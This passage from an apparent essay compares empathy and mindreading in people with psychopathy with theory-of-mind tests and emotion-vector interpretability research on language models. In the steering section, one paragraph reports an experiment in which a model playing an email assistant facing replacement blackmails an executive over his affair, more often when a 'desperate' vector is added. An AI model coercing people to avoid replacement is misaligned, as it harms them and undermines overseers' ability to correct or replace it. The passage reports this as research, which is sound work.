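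These prisoners did better on the second question because the figure distracted them less. But the task may not measure mindreading. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found that people slowed down just as much. The prisoners may simply have been better at ignoring things that didn't matter to them, whether or not those things had minds.

The pattern is similar for other people's pain. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched clips of emotional interactions between hands, and while they took part in similar interactions themselves. When participants just watched, the brain areas involved in their own experiences responded less in the offenders than in the others. When the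 researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the clips, much of this difference disappeared.

But deliberate effort doesn't always have this effect. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of everyday injuries, such as a finger caught in a drawer. The prisoners imagined some of the injuries happening to themselves and others happening to somebody else. The 37 men who scored 30 or more on the checklist showed a typical response to pain when they imagined being hurt themselves, including in the insula and amygdala. When they imagined somebody else being hurt, their response was abnormal. Across all the prisoners, those with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in both the insula and the amygdala.

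A later study, *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, found much the same in the brain waves of 100 female students. Callous students responded less to pictures of injuries when they imagined the injuries happening to somebody else, but not when they imagined them happening to themselves.

The instructions may explain why Meffert's results differ from these. Meffert's team asked participants to share a feeling, whereas Decety's team asked its participants only to picture the injury happening to someone else. If so, people with psychopathy can reuse their own response to pain when they put themselves in another person's place, but they don't do so just from thinking about that person.

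Two smaller studies measured both brain activity and accuracy. *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy* compared 11 imprisoned psychopaths with 18 healthy people. The prisoners were no worse overall at recognising emotions and judging what other people felt, although their amygdala was less active during these tasks. Chang and colleagues describe a study in which offenders with psychopathy also judged feelings correctly. They had less activity than the comparison group in areas linked to watching and performing actions, and more in areas people use for thinking about minds. This suggests that they reached the right answers with less simulation and more reasoning. But both studies were small, the second with only 14 people in each group, so neither could have ruled out a small loss of accuracy.

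Chang and colleagues use the difference between ability and inclination to explain how someone can be a skilled manipulator and still seem oblivious to other people. Someone who is deceiving another person has a reason to think about what that person believes, but most everyday encounters don't provide one. A bystander with psychopathy might walk past the accident without thinking about the driver. If the same bystander noticed that the driver had left the keys in the car, they would want to know how long the driver would be busy, and they could probably work it out.

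This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that people with psychopathy are less inclined to infer other people's mental states comes from a few experiments in which participants counted dots or watched hands. There is much more evidence that people with psychopathy care less about what happens to others.

### Prisoners' judgements of accidents

In 2012 Liane Young and colleagues gave prisoners stories like the one about the powder in the coffee. Prisoners with psychopathy considered accidental harm more acceptable than other prisoners did. They seem to have understood that the woman meant no harm, and the friend's death apparently mattered less to them.

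Most people find accidents hard to judge because the intention was innocent but the result was terrible. The autistic adults in Moran's study gave more weight to the result, while the prisoners with psychopathy gave more weight to the intention. If blunted emotion stopped people from understanding intentions, the prisoners should have had trouble excusing the woman because of her innocent belief, but they did so more readily than the other groups.

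As in the earlier studies, though, the prisoners didn't have to infer what the woman believed. The explanation is also rather flexible, since Young's team attributed the brain-damaged patients' leniency about attempted murder to a weak reaction to bad intentions, and the prisoners' leniency about accidents to a weak reaction to bad results. Both may be true, but they imply different emotional deficits, and these experiments didn't measure what anybody felt.

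### Reduced emotion is not absent emotion

People with psychopathy do have emotions, though these are weaker in some respects. PsyPost's *When made to feel sad men with psychopathic traits shift their visual focus to anger* describes an experiment in which men with more psychopathic traits reported feeling sad when researchers tried to make them sad. The boys in Jones's study who expected less fear expected about as much disgust and embarrassment as the other boys. Even a high checklist score doesn't guarantee blunted emotion, because only four of the 20 items are mainly about lack of feeling. Someone could in principle score zero on all four and still reach 32, although this would be unusual.

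People with psychopathy may also feel less pain themselves. Aftermath's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026) summarises a review of research on people in the general population, which linked psychopathic traits with a higher tolerance for pain and weaker brain responses to other people's pain. This fits the placebo experiments, in which people who felt less pain also responded less to someone else's. But people who tolerate more pain don't necessarily feel less of it, and the prisoners Decety studied responded normally when they imagined their own injuries.

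A simulation theorist can therefore object that people with psychopathy still have enough feeling to simulate others, especially when they try. This objection is strongest for anger, which matters most if the driver means to confront the cyclist. Psychopathy doesn't remove anger, and a quick temper is one of the signs that assessors look for. But a bystander with psychopathy would probably lack the alarm and concern of a driver who means to help.

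Scoring mistakes about hostile and kind intentions separately would be a better test than a total score. If people need to simulate an emotion to infer the intention that goes with it, people with psychopathy should recognise hostile intentions about as well as anyone but often miss kind ones. If people can rely on knowledge instead, those with psychopathy should recognise both. Researchers would also have to check that people with psychopathy weren't simply expecting hostility from everyone.

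### Whether early emotion built the skill

Adults with psychopathy might also have learned to read minds as children, when they had more feeling to learn from. This is less likely than for someone who lost an emotion through a brain injury in middle age, because callous traits often appear in childhood and persist. Song and colleagues cite a study in which understanding emotions helped most children develop a theory of mind, but children with strong callous-unemotional traits developed one even though they had trouble understanding emotions. These children seem to have learned it some other way.

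Song and colleagues found about the same deficit in children and adolescents (−0.111) as in adults (−0.147). If callous children gradually found another method, their deficit should shrink as they grow up. The two groups were different people, so the comparison can't show how any individual child developed. It does suggest that callous children are not far behind, and so have little to make up later.

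Studies of psychopathy suggest that children can learn to read intentions without being much moved by other people's distress. They can't show whether a child with no emotions at all would learn to do so, because even the most callous children get angry, enjoy things and want things, and could learn about other minds from those experiences.

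## How well language models infer beliefs and intentions

A language model may have no feelings of its own to learn from, whereas even the most callous child has some. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. If it can work out what people intend, and really has no emotions, then the general necessity claim is false. Researchers have been testing how well models infer beliefs and intentions since the early 2020s, and the results depend a lot on the task.

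### Stories about mistaken beliefs

Most of the early tests were written versions of the false-belief task. Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new tasks. A model solved a task only if it answered correctly for all eight versions of the story, including some in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them in 2023, about as many as six-year-old children do, while the earlier GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent.

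In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and on hints, where it had to infer from an indirect remark what the speaker wanted. It did worse on faux pas, stories in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker had known. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly, so it could make the inference but didn't commit to an answer when the question didn't require one.

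Small changes to a story could undo these successes. In one standard task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a woman who has never seen inside reads the label. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would think it held chocolate, apparently because the story resembled others in which that was the right answer.

The main complaint about story tests is that the stories follow a few patterns. Models have met many like them in training, so a model can get the right answer from the pattern without keeping track of what anyone believes. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, showed how easily this happens. They trained a small model on three theory-of-mind tests, separately and in combination, rewarding it for correct answers. On one test of beliefs in conversations, its accuracy rose from 27 to 91.5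 per cent. On a test left out of the training, the trained versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for the model before this training.

One of their results is very hard to explain unless the model used a shortcut. They trained a version of the model on questions about what one character thinks another thinks, with up to three layers of belief, and then tested it on questions with four. It got 94.2 per cent of the four-layer questions right but only 73.3 per cent of the one-layer questions, which should be the easiest for a model that tracks the characters' beliefs.

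Researchers have also written programs that search for stories that models get wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored slightly above chance on the stories one such program found. Training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 points, but Sarangi and Salam's results make that gain hard to interpret.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

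A model can correctly identify what someone believes and then fail to use that information. Yuling Gu and colleagues designed a test called SimpleToM to measure this. In one of its stories, a shopper picks up a can of crisps and walks to the till, and the reader knows that the crisps are mouldy. The model has to answer whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

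Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the test to three small models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4 per cent of the questions about what the character knew, but only 28.9 per cent of those about what the character would do. There were two answers to choose from, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The model seems to have predicted what someone who knew about the mould would do. In the roadside example, a model like this would correctly answer that the driver never saw the van, but then predict that the driver will chase it.

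Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent, so it already had much of the knowledge it needed but wasn't applying it. Help with one type of question didn't always improve its answers to another. Showing the model an answered question from a related story raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

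Larger models have narrowed this gap, and one of them seems to have closed it, at least for beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026) reversed the false-belief task. They told the model what a character should end up believing, rather than asking what the character believed, and the model had to bring this about by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To make Olivia think the clock is still in the cupboard, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it. Some goals required one character to have a false belief about what another believed. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story with the same outcome and asked the model ordinary questions about it. The table gives the pass rates on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

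| | Answered questions about the beliefs | Brought the beliefs about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Four models that perform similarly when answering questions perform very differently when they have to act. Only GPT-5 beat the human volunteers, who scored between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is fairly demanding, since all 40 volunteers had to pass two practice tasks before taking part. But GPT-5's success varied more than theirs when the setting of the same task changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that models depend more than people do on associations between words. The characters went wherever the model sent them, so it never had to work out what they wanted.

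In a persuasion game that Jared Moore and colleagues published in 2025, a player had to change someone's choice by deciding which facts to reveal, and could ask what the person already knew and cared about. People did better than OpenAI's o1-preview, mostly because they thought to ask. When the researchers told players at the start what the person knew and preferred, the model did better than people.

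### Playing against someone who adapts

Games are harder to solve by recalling a familiar story, because the other player's next move depends on what has happened so far. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 model agents play two such games. The agents were repeated runs of four models, all available in 2025, so the effective sample of models is closer to four than to 2,099.

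In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations. Each player completed 150 rounds. Some of the models played a second version, in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

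| | Average payoff per round | When predicting first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | About 27 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 matched people without any prompting, and GPT-4.1 did so when it had to predict first. Without this step, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in at least 95 per cent of rounds, which an employer that adapts can easily exploit. Predicting first raised every model's payoff, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Part of the benefit may have come from the models varying their choices more.

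Sohail and colleagues then fitted several mathematical descriptions of strategy to the choices. The one that best fit both people and GPT-5 describes a player who considers how their own moves will change what the opponent expects. It reproduced people's choices closely but underestimated how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with the options renamed J, Q and Z because models tend to favour some of the usual names. The opponents were three algorithms. The simplest didn't account for the other player's reasoning, and each of the others reasoned one step further than the one before. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, by 1.58 standard deviations overall, and was the only player whose score improved as the opponents became more sophisticated. People's scores fell slightly. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one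 step beyond each opponent, whereas people reliably did so only against the simplest.

GPT-5 had some advantages over people. It could see the last ten rounds in its instructions and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. It is also unclear whether GPT-5 won because it judged its opponents' depth correctly. Agents that judged depth correctly more often didn't score reliably higher, although runs of one model may be too similar for such a link to show up.

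Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, point out that a strategy can describe a model's choices well even if the model isn't computing that strategy. For example, a player can win by noticing that the opponent repeats successful moves, without considering what the opponent believes. They therefore used a game of hide-and-seek against algorithms whose exact beliefs they could read. When they told GPT-5.4, a newer model than Sohail's, what its opponent believed, it chose the best action in 96.3 per cent of 54 decisions, up from 66.7 per cent. When it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from earlier rounds, its estimates were less accurate than answering 50 per cent every time.

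Moore's team found the same weakness in an older model. Both models could use information about another mind when someone supplied it, but had trouble getting it themselves. This doesn't show that GPT-5 was winning at rock-paper-scissors without tracking beliefs, since the game and the model were different, but it does mean that the score can't establish whether GPT-5 was tracking them.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested cooperation instead. Two copies of a model each received a profession and the same four words, and had to pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "salt" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "salt", which relates to both professions. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should choose "anchor", because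 the sailor has no reason to think of ovens or of anything the two share. If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "house".

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost perfectly in the first two situations, but struggled in the third unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models picked the right word in only 20 to 30 per cent of games when one player knew more than the other. They often confused their own knowledge with their partner's. When neither player knew the other's profession, at least one player usually picked a word to suit itself.

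These mistakes, like people's egocentric errors, could come from either simulation or a faulty theory. Either way, Gemini's success is better evidence of inference than a high score on stories would be, because the same four words had three different right answers depending on who knew what.

### Hints and incomplete instructions

A player already knows that an opponent wants to win, but someone interpreting a remark or a vague request has to work out what the speaker wants, much as a bystander does. People increasingly expect models to do this. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 requests to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that users had become more indirect, left more unsaid and wrote more in fragments.

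What a remark means can depend on what both people know. "Can you open the window?" is normally a request. If the handle is broken, and each person knows that the other knows, it is more likely a real question about whether the window still opens. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) built 200 simulated conversations around remarks of this kind, including threats and sarcasm, and varied what each person knew. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, often chose a reply that didn't fit the listener's beliefs.

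Later studies have found that many models still have trouble with implied meaning. In *DRInQ* (2026), a test of what speakers imply in conversation, people averaged 89 per cent and most of the twelve models scored around 60, though these included older models such as GPT-4o. The models tended to read too much into a cue. In one case they took a speaker's confident manner for condescension, while people knew that the two speakers were siblings and thought the speaker was trying to help. A bystander makes the same kind of mistake when he sees the driver walk over fast and concludes that the driver must be angry.

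*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages on sentences containing "if". When someone says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten pounds", most listeners infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn, though the sentence doesn't strictly say so. They are less likely to reason this way about "If you're hungry, there's soup on the stove", since the soup is there in any case. The human participants told the two kinds of sentence apart fairly consistently. The models were reliable on the strict logic, but few were as sensitive to this difference as people. Some read every "if" as "only if", and others kept to the literal meaning.

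Tests of incomplete instructions use much newer models. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. Each model received the original instructions for each task, and also requests from simulated users, such as a retired person or a manager in a hurry, who put the task in their own words. The models met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the simulated users' requests.

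Misunderstanding what people want may explain only part of why models did worse with a simulated user. In 59.9 per cent of the cases where a model did worse, it had acted on what the user asked for but still got something wrong, which could be a misreading or poor execution. In another 17.1 per cent, it lost points only on things the user never mentioned. In 11.2 per cent, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to check, and the model lost points for doing as the user asked.

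The models were not good at finding out what users had left unsaid. Only 24 per cent of their questions were about a missing requirement, and making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting didn't help. Some models rarely ask at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, in a test with incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

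*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 20,160 runs, with different parts of the instructions made vague or left out. When the goal was unclear, as when a request for a line count became a request for "a suitable summary", the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, the models completed nearly as many tasks as before, but their rate of keeping to the restrictions fell by 73.0 points. Some of these restrictions were nowhere in the instructions, and a human assistant might have broken them too. Neither Huang's team nor Li's gave the tasks to people, so their results show that models often fail to do what a user wants, but not that they are worse than people at inferring it.

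### Naming what someone feels

Language models have outscored people on tests of emotional intelligence, where they should do worst if they fail because they have no feelings to draw on. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five such tests that psychologists use with people. Typical questions ask what someone would most likely feel when an irritating neighbour moves away, or what would help an upset colleague. The models averaged 81 per cent, while people had averaged 56 per cent when psychologists first tried out the tests. ChatGPT also wrote new questions, which were about as difficult for people as the originals.

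These tests cover knowledge about ordinary situations, without faces, voices or time pressure, and the models may have met some of the questions in training. Even so, models from 2024 beat people on emotion, where a lack of feeling should hurt most. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey, describes a test of belief, intention, desire, emotion and knowledge on which even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs. If a lack of feeling explained this, we would expect the largest gap to be on emotion.

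### What the successes count against

A model's success counts against the general claim that inferring intentions requires affective simulation only if the model really infers what people think or want and has no emotions. The evidence on inference is mixed, but some of it is good. A model that can arrange what Olivia will believe, or choose its words according to what its partner knows, is doing more than recognising a story it has seen before. The best models can clearly infer some beliefs in new situations, though Xie's results show that they don't do so reliably.

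However, someone who thinks inferring intentions requires affective simulation wouldn't expect models to struggle with beliefs, because nobody has to feel anything to know that Olivia didn't see the clock move. Success at rock-paper-scissors, like success at chess, is not evidence that a model can understand anger. Tests of hints, requests and emotional understanding are more relevant, and on these the models range from clearly worse than people to clearly better.

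The models' failures also don't support the claim that inferring intentions requires affective simulation. Llama's predictions about the shopper more than doubled in accuracy after a one-line reminder, even though the reminder didn't give the model feelings.

Whether the models have emotions is a separate question, and their behaviour is weak evidence about it. Researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to emotion concepts and influence what the models do. If those patterns amount to emotions, a model that infers intentions well is not a counterexample to the claim that doing so requires affective simulation.

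### Knowledge borrowed from people with feelings

Even if the models have no emotions, one objection is that people with emotions wrote nearly everything the models learned from. A model can predict what an angry driver will do because many people who have been angry, or have faced someone who was, described what happened next. On this view, the writers did the affective simulation, and the model only repeats the results.

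Inverse planners face the same objection, and the same reply partly works here, because the general claim is about the system that makes the inference. A doctor who has never had a migraine can diagnose one from what patients have said about theirs, and we don't conclude that the patients made the diagnosis. But the objection has more force against a language model, which gets almost all its knowledge of people from what they have written, while an inverse planner gets only a few numbers from them. The objection supports a different claim, that somebody must have had feelings for the knowledge to exist, which no test of a model that learned from human writing can refute.

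If the objection is right about where the knowledge comes from, language models resemble the mindreaders described by some theory-theorists, who learn their theory from their culture. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, notes that a machine's theories must either be built in or inferred from evidence. A language model infers them, mostly from other people's accounts, which already explain behaviour by what people wanted and felt, so it learns these explanations along with the facts. That is also why Gelpí and colleagues could ask GPT-4o for a list of possible motives instead of writing one themselves.

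Some models may have memorised many scenes of anger, for example, without learning a theory of anger that they could apply to unfamiliar cases. Ullman's transparent-bag result suggests memorisation, while GPT-5's uneven results across settings suggest something between memorisation and a theory. A model might also be simulating in a limited sense. When it works as an agent, the same network chooses its own actions and predicts other people's, so it could be reusing its own decision-making to predict theirs, as a simulation theorist would expect, with or without any feeling. Cuzzolin thinks a machine should use its own decision-making this way when it meets someone it knows nothing about.

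The knowledge that language models get from human writing should be weakest on feelings that people seldom write down. Jealousy and road rage are widely described, but there must be small irritations and reliefs that most people would recognise at once and hardly anyone has described. If having feelings helps people read others, they should have an advantage over models in these cases. If a model did as well as people, it would be hard to argue that it was only repeating what it had read. Schlegel's questions are about much more familiar situations, so they can't show whether people have that advantage.

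## Emotion representations inside language models

A model might predict what an angry driver will do by using stored knowledge, or by reusing a representation that also shapes its own behaviour. Test scores don't show which it does, but researchers can investigate this directly by recording and changing any part of the model's activity while it runs, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

### Finding a concept and testing it

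A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then adjusts based on the earlier text. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. If there is a direction for anger, the numbers lie further along it when the text involves more anger.

To find the direction for a concept such as anger, researchers average the model's activity over text that involves anger and subtract the average over other text. They can then check whether new text about anger moves the activity in the same direction. This wouldn't show that the model uses the direction, so they also steer the model by adding the direction to its activity or subtracting it, and see whether the output changes.

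Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived a vector for each of 171 emotion words from the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic has since surpassed. For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers describe the stories as third-person, though their instructions also asked for some first-person narration. To get each vector, they averaged Claude's activity over the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

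The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in Claude's later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

Similar emotions have similar vectors. The main dimension along which the vectors vary correlates with how pleasant people consider each emotion (0.81), and another correlates with how intense they consider it (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might give the same result. The steering experiments are more informative.

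### Steering what a model prefers and does

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to defrauding elderly people, and scored each activity based on these choices. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

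The researchers then added 35 of the vectors, one at a time, while Claude read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, these changes correlated at 0.85 with the original correlations, so adding the vector for an emotion that went with popular activities tended to make an activity more popular.

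Some of this effect may come from Claude misreading the options. Under fairly strong steering toward "blissful", Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". The preference experiment used even stronger steering, and at that strength Claude's description of the activity no longer mentioned fraud.

Steering a tenth as strong as in the preference experiment also changed Claude's behaviour. In one test, Claude played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced, and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. This rose to 72 per cent when the researchers added the "desperate" vector, and fell to zero when they added "calm" instead. Misreading is a less likely explanation with such weak steering.

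Such effects don't require a sophisticated model. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong steered nine models with at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. One of the models was GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters and which few people would say has feelings. Being able to change a model's tone by adding a vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has emotions.

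### An emotion for each moment

Claude's emotion vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at a given point, whoever it belongs to. They don't seem to persist the way a person's emotions can. A driver who is furious about a scraped door, for example, is usually still furious while giving directions to a passer-by.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in Claude's reply. In one, the user was nervous about AI. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with their activity just before Claude's reply (0.11). This correlation should have been much higher if Claude simply caught the user's emotion, as Lisa catches John's disgust. The activity just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the activity during the reply. The "loving" vector rose before every reply, whatever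 the user felt.

The vectors also track the emotions of people mentioned in a text. When a passage described two people with different emotions and then referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again while the vector for the other's stayed low. Claude can evidently retrieve a character's emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant.

The researchers also looked for a vector that would show a character's emotion all the time, even while the character talked about something else. In dialogues like those they had trained it on, their best attempt identified the right emotion out of 15 far more often than chance. In ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that Claude either has no such lasting state or stores it in a form their method can't detect.

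### The speaker and the other speaker

To see whether Claude distinguishes its own emotions from other people's, Sofroniew and colleagues had it write dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They extracted one set of vectors for each speaker's emotion from that speaker's own turns and another set from the other speaker's turns.

The vector for a fearful user while the user is talking is almost the same as the vector for a fearful assistant while the assistant is talking. But the vector for a fearful user while the *assistant* is talking is nearly orthogonal to both, so activity can change along it with little change along the other two. Claude therefore represents the speaker's emotion separately from the listener's.

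Neither kind of vector is specific to the assistant. The researchers got much the same vectors when they replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters. They didn't find a set of vectors used only for the assistant, but they can't rule one out.

An appendix to the paper describes how the two kinds of vector interact. The researchers said "Hi, Claude" and added one vector while Claude replied. The table describes some of the replies, and its last column lists the present-speaker vectors most similar to each of the other-speaker vectors.

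| Emotion | Reply when added as the present speaker's | Reply when added as the other speaker's | Most similar present-speaker vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afraid | Pleads for help | Tells the user they are safe | Valiant, paranoid, vigilant |
| Nervous | Keeps doubting whether to speak | Tells the user not to worry | Impatient, grumpy, irritated |
| Angry | Rambles in a vaguely threatening way | Apologises | Sorry, guilty, docile |
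| Loving | Says the user deserves love | Grieves for somebody who has gone | Grief-stricken, heartbroken, overwhelmed |

The other-speaker vectors seem to include a reaction to the emotion as well as the emotion itself. There may be some emotional contagion, since "afraid" was among the six present-speaker vectors most similar to "the other speaker is afraid". But all the similarities were modest, at 0.36 or less on a scale where 1 means identical. Some replies also made no sense, such as Claude welcoming the user to a luxury car dealership when the researchers added the "the other speaker is surprised" vector.

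Across all the emotions, the more intense the other speaker's emotion was, the less intense the present speaker's tended to be (a correlation of −0.47). The pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was almost unrelated (0.07). If Claude mirrored the other speaker, both correlations should be strongly positive. But Claude wrote the dialogues, so the pattern could partly reflect which pairs of emotions it writes most convincingly.

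Knowing how to respond to an angry person is also different from knowing what that person intends. A bystander who apologises to the driver may not know whether the driver is about to hit someone. The appendix reports measurements only of Claude's replies, so it doesn't show whether the other-speaker vectors help Claude work out what people will do.

Another experiment in the appendix comes closer to mindreading. The researchers asked Claude "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" was. When they added the "angry" vector, Claude described a man with clenched fists and bared teeth, and when they added "happy", it described an elated man. The same vectors also changed Claude's answers when it was asked how it felt, though it hedged more in those answers. This resembles the egocentric errors of Silani's volunteers, except that "he" referred to no one, so no answer could be right or wrong.

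### Does this count as simulation?

The same emotion vectors are active when Claude writes about a desperate character and when it behaves desperately itself. This looks like reuse, which the combined definition of simulation requires. (The definition also requires both states to be mental states, so the answer depends partly on whether models have emotions, which the next section discusses.)

However, the definition requires the observer's mechanism to be the same type as the one that produced the other person's state. A driver's anger comes from a brain and a body, whereas Claude's "angry" vector comes from a network trained on text. On a strict reading, Claude can't simulate the driver at all, although it might simulate another copy of Claude. On Heal's looser view, it is enough for the two mechanisms to follow the same principles. Claude may partly meet that standard, since its emotion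 vectors are organised rather like human emotions and affect its behaviour in roughly the ways one would expect.

Claude's separate vectors for the other speaker's emotions count against simple mirroring. Lisa recognizes John's disgust using the same mechanism that produces her own, but when Claude replies to a frightened user, it represents the user's fear with a different vector from the one it would use for a frightened assistant.

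The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from stories resemble the present-speaker vectors much more than the other-speaker ones. Claude therefore seems to represent an angry driver in a story with much the same vectors that shape its own replies, but to use different ones for an angry driver who is talking to it. A simulation theorist could accept this difference, because people must also keep track of whose feeling is whose, but it would be odd to say that Claude simulates the people it reads about and not the people it talks to.

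Language models also learn in the reverse of the order that simulation theory describes. Hurley describes simulation as using a mechanism for something other than its primary function. A child gets angry long before attributing anger to anyone, whereas a language model learns to predict text about other people before developers train it to play an assistant with its own manner.

The emotion vectors seem to date from the first stage of training. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with the version that existed before its training as an assistant, and found that the two versions' emotion activity correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had no assistant training.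 Differences between the vectors again correlated with how pleasant people consider the emotions (0.72). The correlation with intensity (0.67) appeared only under some conditions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories for this study too, so some of the structure could come from the way Claude writes about emotion.

If the vectors mainly serve to model characters, Claude uses them for their main purpose when it works out what an angry driver feels, and reuses them when it acts desperately itself. On Hurley's account, Claude would therefore be simulating its characters when it behaves emotionally, not when it reads other people's emotions.

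A theory-theorist would say, more simply, that Claude has one concept of anger and applies it to itself and to others. I think this fits the evidence slightly better, because it doesn't imply that Claude's own emotions came first. But both descriptions predict the same results in every experiment so far.

### Changing the appraisals behind an emotion

The theory-theorist's description would be more convincing if a language model's concept of anger came with principles about what makes people angry. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) tests for such principles using appraisals, the evaluations of an event that Houlihan's model uses to calculate emotions.

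The researchers used 6,800 short descriptions of real events. The writers had reported which of 13 emotions they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and whether someone else had caused it. The researchers found a direction for each appraisal in the activity of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and removed the part it shared with the other appraisals. They then strengthened or weakened that direction while the model predicted the writer's emotion.

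Strengthening the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, while weakening it made "guilt" more common. Making the event seem more pleasant increased "joy" and "pride" answers. In the roadside case, this would be like changing the bystander's belief about whether the cyclist or the driver caused the scrape, and finding that the bystander now attributes a different emotion to the driver.

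The changes worked only in the middle layers. In the early layers they produced results that made no psychological sense, and in the late layers they had no effect. Tak and colleagues also caution that the appraisals may only be correlated with the inferred emotion, or that the model may infer the emotion first. Because they studied only descriptions that the model already answered correctly, they couldn't tell whether appraisals make its answers more accurate.

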